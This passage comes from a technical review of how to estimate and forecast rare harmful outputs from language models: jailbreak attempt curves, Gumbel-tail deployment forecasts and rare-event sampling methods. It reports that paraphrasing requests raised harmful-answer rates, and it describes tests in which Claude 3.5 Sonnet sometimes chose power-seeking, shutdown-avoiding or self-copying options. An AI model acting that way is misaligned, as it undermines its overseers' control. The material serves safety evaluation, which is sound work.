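| 3B model: prompts with no hit in 10,000 attempts | 0 of 400 | 5 of 400 | 39 of 400 |
| 7B model: prompts with no hit in 10,000 attempts | 4 of 400 | 25 of 400 | 43 of 400 |

Changing the judge alters the steepness of the curve but not its general shape. For the 3B model, the standard deviation of ln p rises from 0.55 with Granite's labels to 1.16 with HarmBench's and 1.40 when both must agree. A wider spread makes success grow more gradually with the number of attempts, so a tester can't use an exponent measured with one judge for another.

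The comparison between the two models also depends partly on the judge. With Granite's labels, the typical prompt is about a quarter as likely to elicit a harmful answer from the 7B model as from the 3B model, but with HarmBench's labels it is more likely to elicit one from the 7B model. Under all three sets of labels, though, more prompts have elicited no harmful answer from the 7B model after 10,000 attempts than from the 3B model. Because Biroli tuned the attack separately for each model, even a perfect judge wouldn't make this a fair test of which model is safer.

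## Can a thousand test queries forecast a much larger deployment?

When a tester repeats attempts on a fixed set of prompts, the prompts with high p produce the behavior early, and success at large N depends on the prompts with the lowest p. In deployment, where most queries are new and get a single answer, the highest values of p matter most. One query with p = 0.1 adds more risk than a million queries with p = 10^−9 combined. As more queries arrive, it becomes more likely that some have an unusually high p. To forecast deployment risk, the tester therefore has to estimate how high p will get among queries she hasn't seen.

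Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast the highest p in a deployment by extrapolating from the highest values of p in a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries. In their own tests, with deployments up to 900 times larger than the test set, most forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a later independent test on real users' prompts, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

### Three measures of deployment risk

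Suppose n deployment queries have elicitation probabilities p_1, …, p_n. Jones and colleagues define three risks:

- worst-query risk = max(p_1, …, p_n)
- behavior frequency = P(p > τ) for a random query and a chosen threshold τ
- aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)⋯(1 − p_n)

A thousand queries with p = 0.001 each have the same aggregate risk, 63%, as a single query with p = 0.63. Only the single query, however, produces a high worst-query risk or exceeds a threshold of 0.5. A developer who fears that users will share one reliable jailbreak should look at the worst-query risk. If a single harmful answer would be a catastrophe, the aggregate risk matters more.

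All three can be calculated from one function. Let Q(n) be the value of p that one query in n reaches or exceeds:

P(p ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

The forecast worst-query risk among n queries is Q(n). The behavior frequency is 1/n′, where Q(n′) = τ. For the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw n random values of p, using the measured distribution for common queries and the forecast for queries rarer than one in m. They then combine these values with the formula above.

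A test with m = 1,000 queries gives a good estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000). It contains no direct information about Q(100,000), so the tester has to extrapolate.

### Extending the line of highest scores

The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries. The method has to distinguish a query with p = 10^−4 from one with p = 10^−6 even if neither has yet produced the behavior.
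2. Convert each p to an elicitation score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score is −2.63 for p = 10^−6, −2.22 for 10^−4, −0.83 for 0.1 and 0.37 for 0.5. It goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so no forecast can produce a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Pair each with the logarithm of S, the estimated share of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line by least squares: ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative.
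4. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign before b.) Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line in these units is a power law for the logarithm of p:

−ln Q(n) = A·n^(−c), with c = −1/a and A = e^(b/a)

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. The factor doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm, so we can use base 10. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% begins at p = 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at p = 10^−4. Then −log10 Q(n) falls from 6 at n = 100 to 4 at n = 1,000, and the forecast multiplies it by 2/3 again for each further tenfold increase in n.

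| Number of queries n | −log10 Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.0022 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 0.065 |

The worst of 100,000 queries should have a p of about 0.017, which is 170 times higher than is typical of the test set. The same line gives the behavior frequency: about one query in 2.6 million would have p above 0.1, and one in 2.4 billion above 0.5. Adding up the whole tail gives an expected 0.13 occurrences among 100,000 answers, so the aggregate risk is about 12%, seven times the worst query's probability. With a million queries, the aggregate risk rises to 73%, though the worst query's p is still only about 0.065.

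The forecast is sensitive to the last few test values. The forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.003 if the top 0.1% had begun at 3 × 10^−5 instead of 10^−4, and about 0.06 if it had begun at 3 × 10^−4. Using ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Some of the uncertainty would remain even if we knew the distribution perfectly, because the highest p among 100,000 queries depends on which queries arrive. In this example, it would fall between 0.007 and 0.09 in 90% of deployments. Forecasting the highest p to within a factor of ten is therefore close to the best anyone could expect here.

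### Why should the points lie on a line?

The justification comes from extreme value theory, which does for the largest values in a sample what the central limit theorem does for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values approaches one of three distributions, the Gumbel, the Fréchet or the Weibull, whatever distribution the values themselves have. An equivalent result concerns the values above a high threshold. The chance that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than y approaches

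(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution, where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, summarizes the three cases. When ξ is above 0, the tail is heavy and shrinks only as a power of y. When ξ is below 0, the values have an upper limit. When ξ = 0, the Gumbel case, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ), whose logarithm is linear in y. Jones and colleagues assume this last case for the elicitation scores and call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

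They expect ξ = 0 by analogy with training. When developers train a language model with more compute, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the loss is itself −ln of a probability. Searching n queries for the highest p is also a kind of optimization, so −ln(−ln p) for the best query found might grow linearly with ln n. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but they don't derive it from anything known about models or queries.

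Jones and colleagues also argue that the line should hold whenever the maximum tends toward a Gumbel, whatever the scores' distribution, but this is true only in the limit. The maximum of normal draws tends toward a Gumbel, for example, yet the normal tail still bends over any realistic range. One in 100 draws is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, one in 1,000 more than 3.09, one in 10,000 more than 3.72, and one in 100,000 more than 4.26. The steps shrink from 0.76 to 0.63 to 0.55, while a straight line would keep adding 0.76. If the scores in the example above were normal, the worst of 100,000 queries would have a p of about 0.007 instead of 0.017.

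Ten points are far too few to check the tail's shape. When ξ is estimated from k values above the threshold, the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.32 for k = 10 and ξ = 0. The next table shows forecasts from three tails that have the same value and slope at the one-in-1,000 query but differ in ξ by less than that error.

| Number of queries n | Q(n), ξ = −0.2 | Q(n), ξ = 0 | Q(n), ξ = 0.2 |
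|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.0041 |
| 100,000 | 0.0044 | 0.017 | 0.088 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0085 | 0.065 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.018 | 0.45 | practically 1 |

At 10,000 queries, the three forecasts differ by a factor of three. At a billion, the lowest forecast is that the model almost never shows the behavior on any query, and the highest is that some queries elicit it every time. With ξ = −0.2, no query would ever have a p above 0.022.

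Zhou shows that estimates of ξ from a small sample can be misleading. A pilot with 2,000 prompts estimated ξ from the 100 most toxic outputs in each condition, and the estimates differed by 0.28 between a normal model and one with noise added to its inputs. The fits passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a true difference of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 1,570 values above the threshold in each condition.

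The estimated tail also depends on the scale of measurement. Zhou scored outputs from four open models with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. On the probability scale, the estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests an extremely heavy tail, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. When the probabilities were converted to log-odds, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0. This somewhat supports transforming probabilities before fitting a tail, as the elicitation score does. But the confidence interval excluded zero for two of the four models, and log-odds resemble the elicitation score only when p is near 1. Zhou also measured the toxicity of single outputs, whereas Q(n) describes how p varies between queries.

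### Nineteen requests, 100,000 queries each

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, using a language model to write 100,000 differently worded queries for each request. They split the queries at random into small test sets and large deployment sets, made a forecast from each test set, and compared it with the actual values in the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models that Anthropic developed them from.

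Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used stand-ins for p. The main one was the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the information, which can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of one key word in that sentence, given the words before it, because the probability of the whole sentence was usually tiny.

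As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all m elicitation scores and used it to estimate the extremes. They call this the log-normal method because it assumes −ln p is log-normal. Biroli's model of repeated attempts instead assumes that p itself is log-normal. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
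|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (47-fold) | 2.4 (235-fold) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (6-fold) | 3.7 (4,500-fold) |
| Aggregate risk, m = 1,000 | 1.3 (19-fold) | 2.5 (330-fold) |

Forecasts for the worst query were off by 47-fold on average, but the paper also reports that 72% of them were within a factor of ten. Both can be true if the other 28% were off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. These large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in p itself was below 0.02. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

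The size of the test set made a clear difference to the Gumbel-tail method but hardly any to the baseline. These are the errors for worst-query risk, again in powers of ten:

| Method | m | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail | 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Gumbel-tail | 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Log-normal | 100 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Log-normal | 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

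The two methods did equally well with 100 test queries and 10,000 deployment queries. In a sample of 100, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which is hardly an extreme tail. The Gumbel-tail method with m = 100 did better at 90,000 queries than at 10,000, which seems odd but may be chance. For n of 50,000 or more, the 100,000 queries allow only one split per request and model, so these columns come from few forecasts.

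The baseline did worst on behavior frequency because a modest error in Q(n) becomes a large error in how often queries cross a threshold. In the worked example, a normal tail underestimates p for the worst of 100,000 queries by a factor of 2.3. It underestimates how often queries reach p = 0.017 by a factor of about five, predicting one in 500,000 instead of one in 100,000, and this error grows at higher thresholds.

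For behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues also averaged the forecasts from 1,000 random test sets of the same size. This cut the Gumbel-tail error from 0.80 to 0.38, so about half of that error came from which queries happened to be tested. The baseline error barely fell, from 3.7 to 3.5, because it is mostly systematic.

The aggregate-risk test covered up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000, so no query rarer than one in 100,000 could appear in it. Jones and colleagues note that this slightly understates the true risk for the larger deployments. The test therefore also provides no evidence about the tail beyond 100,000 queries.

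### Forecasts that run high

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased method. But the highest p among n queries exceeds the true Q(n) with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%, so a forecaster who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the worst query 63% of the time. The baseline's rate is closer to 63% than the Gumbel-tail method's, although the baseline's errors are larger. The Gumbel-tail method overestimates the risk more often than it underestimates it, and overestimates are less dangerous in a safety test.

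Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace part of the upward bias to how the method assigns ranks. It treats the highest of m scores as a one-in-(m + 1) score. The highest score is sometimes far rarer than that, and these cases weigh heavily because the fit uses the logarithm of the rank. Averaged on a log scale, the highest of 1,000 scores is a one-in-1,780 score, while the tenth highest is close to its assigned rank of one in 100. The fitted line therefore tends to climb too steeply. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that when the line is fitted to ten points, the net bias is upward for a deployment of any size, and that other ways of assigning ranks would remove it.

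The forecasts did less well in a test of practical use. Jones and colleagues had two models write test queries, one costing 10 to 100 times more per query, and used the forecasts to predict which would find the higher p for the same money. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100.

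### Sampled answers instead of a fixed sentence

The probability of a fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm because it leaves out every other wording of the same information. The experiments so far therefore test whether extremes can be extrapolated to larger numbers of queries, but not whether the forecasts would match the rate of harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues checked this on a smaller scale by sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They counted an answer as a hit if the key word appeared anywhere in it. For each request, they used 10,000 queries and sampled 100 answers per query, or 500 where hits were scarce. They kept only requests for which none of the first 100 queries had a p of 0.5 or more. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the deployment sets had 1,000 to 10,000.

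Forecasts of the worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The error in p was 0.172 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. Assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query gave errors of 0.47 and 0.29, respectively. Where the highest p was below 0.5 in testing but above it in deployment, the forecasts predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This detection rate doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms.

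These errors are much smaller than those for the fixed sentence, mainly because the probabilities were much higher. If the true value is 0.6, even a forecast of 0.1 is off by only a factor of six. Sampling also biases the forecasts upward. If 1,000 queries all had p = 0.01, the highest estimate from 100 answers each would typically be 0.05 or 0.06 by chance, and a line through the ten highest estimates would predict even higher values in a larger deployment. This experiment could not detect that bias because Jones and colleagues estimated the deployment values from samples too, so chance inflated both the forecasts and the values they were compared with.

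Testers could sample fewer answers. Only the ten highest scores enter the fit, so Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling answers to a query once its score is unlikely to be in the top ten. They also suggest importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later used to estimate p.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst query in a new set. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They had 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests) and used a random 30% to predict the other 70%. The predictions matched well. This was much easier than a long forecast, because the second set was only 2.3 times larger and contained paraphrases of the same requests. If F is the observed share, the formula also gives zero risk for any τ above the highest test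 value. Forecasting a much larger deployment would again require an assumption about the tail.

### Misaligned actions

The second group of experiments had no attacker. Companies usually adapt a model to a task with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. Some system prompts might make the model more willing to act against its developer's intentions. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts that varied in tone and detail, for assistants in 21 fields such as sales, medicine and education. They combined these with 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own data elsewhere. For each question, p was the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

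| Worst-query risk, average error in p | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Questions where no test prompt reached 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Scores combined over ten questions | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The second row matters most, because a developer who has already seen the model choose the misaligned option doesn't need a forecast. In that row, the Gumbel-tail method has only a small advantage over the baseline, and the advantage disappears when scores are combined over several questions. The method again did much better on behavior frequency, with an average error of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the baseline.

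Encouragingly, the method works for a second kind of behavior and without adversarial queries. But Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were few and synthetic, and that a model's choice between two written options might not match what it does in an open-ended task.

### Rare kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The behavior was a reply that begins with an offensive word, so a single pass through the model gave its probability, p, exactly. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast underestimated the worst case for all of them.

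The forecast can be far off even when the deployment set is only eight times larger than the test set. In one of their examples, they fitted the line to the 50 highest scores among 250 prompts and forecast the highest p among 2,050 others. For Qwen3-0.6B, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 powers of ten). They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates.

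Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into noise from the ranks, curvature of the tail, and the effect of rare kinds of query missing from the test set. The noise tends to raise the forecast when the fit uses ten points. Curvature can raise or lower it, while missing kinds of query can only lower it.

Suppose that in the worked example one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual kind for which p = 0.5. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the line predicts a risk of 0.017 for the worst of 100,000 queries. But the deployment will contain about ten such queries, so the actual worst-query risk will be about 0.5. Fitting a better tail distribution wouldn't correct the forecast, because the high scores in the test set come from ordinary queries.

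This may explain why the two groups found errors in opposite directions. For each request, Jones and colleagues drew all their queries from one model with one set of instructions, so a sample of 1,000 probably covered most of the variety. Real prompts are more diverse. However, in a larger WildChat sample of about 121,000 flagged or toxic prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that scores near the upper end of the tail thinned out faster than a straight line predicts. That would push longer forecasts back toward overestimates.

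Fitting the line to more points doesn't solve the problem either. It reduces the noise, but the extra points come from less extreme queries, so any curvature in the tail makes the forecast less accurate. A tester can at least compare fits with different numbers of points to see whether the tail isn't straight.

Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if the common queries carry little information about the rare ones, no forecaster can succeed, and they propose changing the model instead. They fine-tune it to reduce the forecast error, using many random splits into small test sets and large deployment sets. In two settings that they built to contain rare, risky cases, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On the WildChat prompts, gentler fine-tuning that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and so the typical error by a factor of about 1.8.

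Such training needs a safeguard because it can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest p rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The method also requires measuring p on deployment-sized sets during training, so it suits developers who will need many forecasts for similar queries.

### From a hundred thousand queries to a billion

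None of these experiments tested a forecast across more than three powers of ten. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only because their deployments were small enough to measure, and a developer could have tested that many queries directly. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, about twice the longest range tested, though Jones and colleagues expect that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. Small differences in the tail's shape matter most over such a long range, and rare kinds of query are also much more likely to appear in a deployment that large.

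With a larger test set, the forecast doesn't have to extrapolate as far. Where a single pass gives p, testing a million queries may be practical, and a forecast to a billion then extrapolates by a factor of a thousand. The developer can also keep updating the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest p among the queries received so far and using the fitted line to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Each update uses real queries and extrapolates less far, so the method depends less on the assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

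## Can a rare output's probability be estimated with fewer samples?

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues need an estimate of p for every test query. If p is 10^−4, measuring it to within 10% by direct sampling takes about a million outputs. Several methods save samples by making the behavior common and then correcting for the change. In theory, they could reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10,000 at this p, but in published tests they have reduced it by a factor of about 30 at most, and some did worse than direct sampling.

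### Sampling from another model

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model, the proposal model, that shows the behavior more often than the original. Let P(y) be the probability of output y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the proposal. Let h(y) be 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) gives

p = Σ_y P(y)h(y) = Σ_y q(y)w(y)h(y) = E_q[wh], with w(y) = P(y)/q(y)

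E_q is the average over the proposal's outputs, and w is an output's weight. An output that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the original model does has a weight of 1/1,000. The tester draws N outputs from the proposal and averages w(y)h(y). This average has the correct expected value for any N if the proposal can produce every hit the original model can.

Each term in the average has mean p. Because h² = h, its mean square is E_q[w²h], so the variance of the estimate is (E_q[w²h] − p²)/N. For a relative standard error of r, the standard deviation must equal rp, which gives

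N = (E_q[w²h]/p² − 1)/r²

In direct sampling, q is the original model and every weight is 1, so E_q[w²h] = p. With p = 10^−4 and r = 10%, N is (10,000 − 1)/0.01, or about a million samples.

Now suppose the proposal shows the behavior half the time and keeps the relative probabilities of the hits the same as in the original model. Each hit is then 5,000 times as likely as under the original model, so its weight is 2 × 10^−4. E_q[w²h] is 0.5 × (2 × 10^−4)² = 2 × 10^−8, which is 2p², so N is (2 − 1)/0.01 = 100.

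If the proposal always produced hits in these proportions, every weight would equal p, and a single sample would give p exactly. This proposal is P_S, the original model conditioned on the behavior. But the obvious way to sample from it is to draw from the original model until a hit appears, which takes 1/p draws on average.

### Why uneven weights erode the gain

Real proposals produce some hits far too often and others not often enough. Let g be the share of the proposal's outputs that are hits, and let q_S be the distribution of those hits. Xun and colleagues write the quantity that determines N as

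E_q[w²h]/p² = (1 + χ²)/g, where 1 + χ² is the average of P_S(y)/q_S(y) over the original model's hits

If the two distributions of hits match, χ² is zero. If they differ, the hits that the proposal produces too rarely have large weights, and a few of them can dominate the estimate.

An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate over a long text. A rough model is that the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed among the hits. Under this model, 1 + χ² = e^(2K), where K is the KL divergence in nats between the two distributions of hits. The table gives the samples needed for a 10% error when p = 10^−4 and half of the proposal's outputs are hits.

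| Divergence K between the hits | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 81,000 |
| 4 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 4.4 million |

The proposal is worse than direct sampling when the two models differ by more than about 4.3 nats over the whole answer. An average difference of only 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over a 200-token answer.

Small samples also tend to underestimate p. At 4 nats, half of the proposal's hits have less than 2% of the average weight, because rare hits with very large weights raise the average. A tester who hasn't drawn one of those rare hits will get an estimate that is too low, and she will see little sign of the error in her sample.

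### How Angell and colleagues choose a proposal

Angell and colleagues start with a family of altered versions of the target model and use two refinements to limit the weights. For each of the first t tokens, the proposal mixes the altered model's probabilities with the original's, giving the original a share α. The original model then generates the rest of the answer. Each of the first t tokens has a ratio of at most 1/α, and the later tokens have a ratio of 1, so no weight can exceed (1/α)^t. With α = 0.5 and t = 10, the limit is 1,024.

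They choose the strength of the alteration, α and t by minimizing the divergence from the ideal proposal, which splits into two parts:

KL(P_S‖q) = KL(P_S‖q_S) + ln(1/g)

The first term penalizes a proposal whose hits are unlike the original model's, and the second penalizes one that rarely produces hits. A stronger alteration usually produces hits more often but makes them less like the original model's. Angell and colleagues compare settings without samples from P_S by drawing outputs from many randomly chosen settings and reweighting the hits. They can then use the same outputs to score any other setting.

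The variance can be high even when the divergence is low, because the divergence averages the logarithm of P_S(y)/q(y), while the variance depends on the ratio itself. In their tests, though, the chosen proposal had a lower error for every target model than proposals with the other alteration strengths they tried.

### Ten to twenty times fewer samples

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same five models and 313 requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment. They used a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal per model, then drew 1,000 samples per request. Most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples and say that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^−4.

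The evidence is strongest for probabilities of 10^−3 and above, where 10,000 direct samples contain at least ten hits on average. At p = 10^−4, the same number of samples contains one hit on average and no hits 37% of the time. The comparison left out requests with no direct hits, so the reference values from direct sampling are too high for the requests that remain, by 58% on average at p = 10^−4 and about tenfold at 10^−5. Because these reference values are also noisy, the true gain for the rarest behaviors could be larger or smaller than reported.

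Some of the estimates are far too low to check by direct sampling. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10^−12. Harmful answers may be that rare, or the proposal may have produced only unusual harmful answers and missed the more likely kinds.

The method also worked on prompts that weren't harmful requests. Angell and colleagues measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in two models, using 20 leading questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer.

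### Rewording matters more than sampling error

Because their estimates needed fewer samples, Angell and colleagues could measure how p changes with a request's wording. They had another language model paraphrase each of 309 requests 25 times, without attempting a jailbreak. For one request, the most harmful paraphrase raised the estimated p from 2 × 10^−4 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from about 10^−7 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B.

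These are the highest of 25 estimates, so they overstate the effect of a typical paraphrase. If rewording shifted p at random with a standard deviation of one power of ten, the highest of 25 values would typically be about 90 times the median. Errors in the estimates could also raise the maximum, but direct sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 samples for each of 100 requests, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer was higher with the worst paraphrase than with the original wording. It rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

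A precise estimate of p for one wording is therefore little help in predicting p for other ways of asking for the same thing. Angell and colleagues' forecast for unseen queries, described in the previous section, needed an estimate for every paraphrase. At 500 samples per paraphrase, this took about 3.9 million samples per model, compared with 77 million at 10,000 each.

They suggest using such estimates in the longer forecasts of Jones and colleagues as well. Those forecasts use only the ten highest scores, so the large overestimates that importance sampling occasionally produces would probably be included in the fit.

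### Moving samples to promising partial outputs

Because a model writes one token at a time, it can be clear early on that an answer won't show the behavior. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) therefore recommends reweighting outputs while the model is still writing them, instead of only when they are complete. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample every token from the original model instead of a proposal model, but generate more continuations of partial outputs that look promising.

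The method starts with N empty outputs, each with weight 1/N, and extends them all by a few tokens. It then sorts the partial outputs into bins by a guide score, resamples within each bin so that every bin has about the same number of outputs, and divides each bin's total weight equally among its outputs. After several rounds, the estimate of p is the total weight of the completed outputs that show the behavior.

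For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 partial outputs look promising, and each of these has a 1% chance of ending in the behavior, while the other 990 have no chance. The true p is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^−4. Resampling makes 500 copies of the promising outputs and divides their total weight of 0.01 equally, so each copy has a weight of 2 × 10^−5. About five copies end in the behavior, giving an estimate of 5 × 2 × 10^−5 = 10^−4. A run of 1,000 direct samples would produce a hit only about one time in ten. Resampling reduces the relative standard error from 316% to about 56%, and direct sampling would need about 30 times as many samples to match that.

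The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, but how much it reduces the number of samples needed depends on the guide. The ideal guide is the probability that a partial output will end in the behavior. Before the first token, this probability is p, so computing it would already solve the original problem (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations as the guide early in the text and later switch to a classifier's score for the partial output.

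They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, by estimating the probability p that it would continue one opening with a toxic story. They estimated p as 1.24 × 10^−5 from about a million direct samples. Each run of each method used 14,336 samples. A method's gain is the variance of direct sampling with that many samples divided by the method's variance. The paper doesn't give gains for the last two methods, but they can be calculated from the spread it reports.

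| Method | Average estimate (× 10^−5) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10^−5) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then classifier | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, classifier only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |

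Twisted sequential Monte Carlo trains a small network to steer partial outputs toward the behavior. By this measure, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, importance sampling, and the weighted ensemble with a poor guide were all less precise than direct sampling. The best version of the weighted ensemble only halved the number of samples needed, and Liu and colleagues selected it from many combinations of activations and switching points. Other combinations in the same table had gains of 2.0 and 1.0.

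The differences between each method's average and the reference, which Liu and colleagues emphasize, are mostly noise. The reference is based on 13 hits, and the best method's average over 40 runs still has a standard error of about a quarter of p.

Their second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and 10,000 direct samples as the reference. For three requests with p between 0.25% and 3.8%, the weighted ensemble's average was off by 14% to 26%, while importance sampling was off by 31% to 129%. This isn't a fair test of importance sampling, because the proposal hardly raised the rate of harmful answers. On one request, the proposal gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original model. Direct sampling would also have done well on the two more common behaviors, with relative standard errors of about 16% and 19%. The weighted ensemble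 clearly did better only on the rarest behavior, where it had about a fifth of direct sampling's variance, though that figure comes from five runs.

A related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). If one in ten outputs passes the first of four score thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing all four is 0.1^4 = 10^−4. Each of the larger probabilities is easy to measure, but the method again needs a score that shows how close an output is to the behavior.

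### Path sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a technique from physics that finds rare outputs by repeatedly editing existing ones. They give each output a numerical score φ(y) and define a family of "tilted" distributions:

P_λ(y) = P(y)e^(−λφ(y))/Z(λ)

At λ = 0 this is the original model. A negative λ favors high scores and a positive λ favors low ones. The constant Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

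To sample from P_λ, the method cuts the current output at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If all outputs have the same length, it accepts the new version with probability

min(1, e^(−λ[φ(new) − φ(old)]))

and otherwise keeps the old one. The model's token probabilities cancel because the new ending comes from the model itself, so the tester needs only completions and their scores. She runs this chain for a series of λ values. Neighboring values produce overlapping ranges of scores, which lets her estimate all the Z(λ) together and reconstruct the original distribution, including its tails.

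Dorman and colleagues tested path sampling on TinyStories-8M, using 100-token continuations of one prompt. One of their two scores was a readability index that estimates the school age needed to understand a text. The model was meant to write for children, so a high score was a failure. They compared about 4.2 million direct completions with a path-sampling run of roughly the same number of tokens, about 400 million.

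Path sampling estimated densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, with much narrower confidence intervals in the tails. Many of the extreme outputs repeated one syllable dozens of times. These outputs were unlike anything in the training data, yet the model gave some of them a high probability.

The tail estimates had not fully settled, as doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues conclude only that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. A chain that rarely moves between different kinds of output can also look stable while missing some of those kinds.

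The main obstacle to using this method in safety testing is finding a score that changes gradually. Readability does, so the chain can improve a text step by step. But a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent deleted a file can't guide the chain until it has sampled a deletion. Dorman and colleagues say that such rare properties need a smoothly varying substitute that correlates well with the real target.

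### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of a model, either earlier or altered, in which failures are common. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, measure the failure rate in blends of this version and the original, then extrapolate to estimate the original's rate. Each blend is a weighted average of the two models' raw scores for each token, where the original's weight, α, ranges from 0 (only the less safe version) to 1 (only the original).

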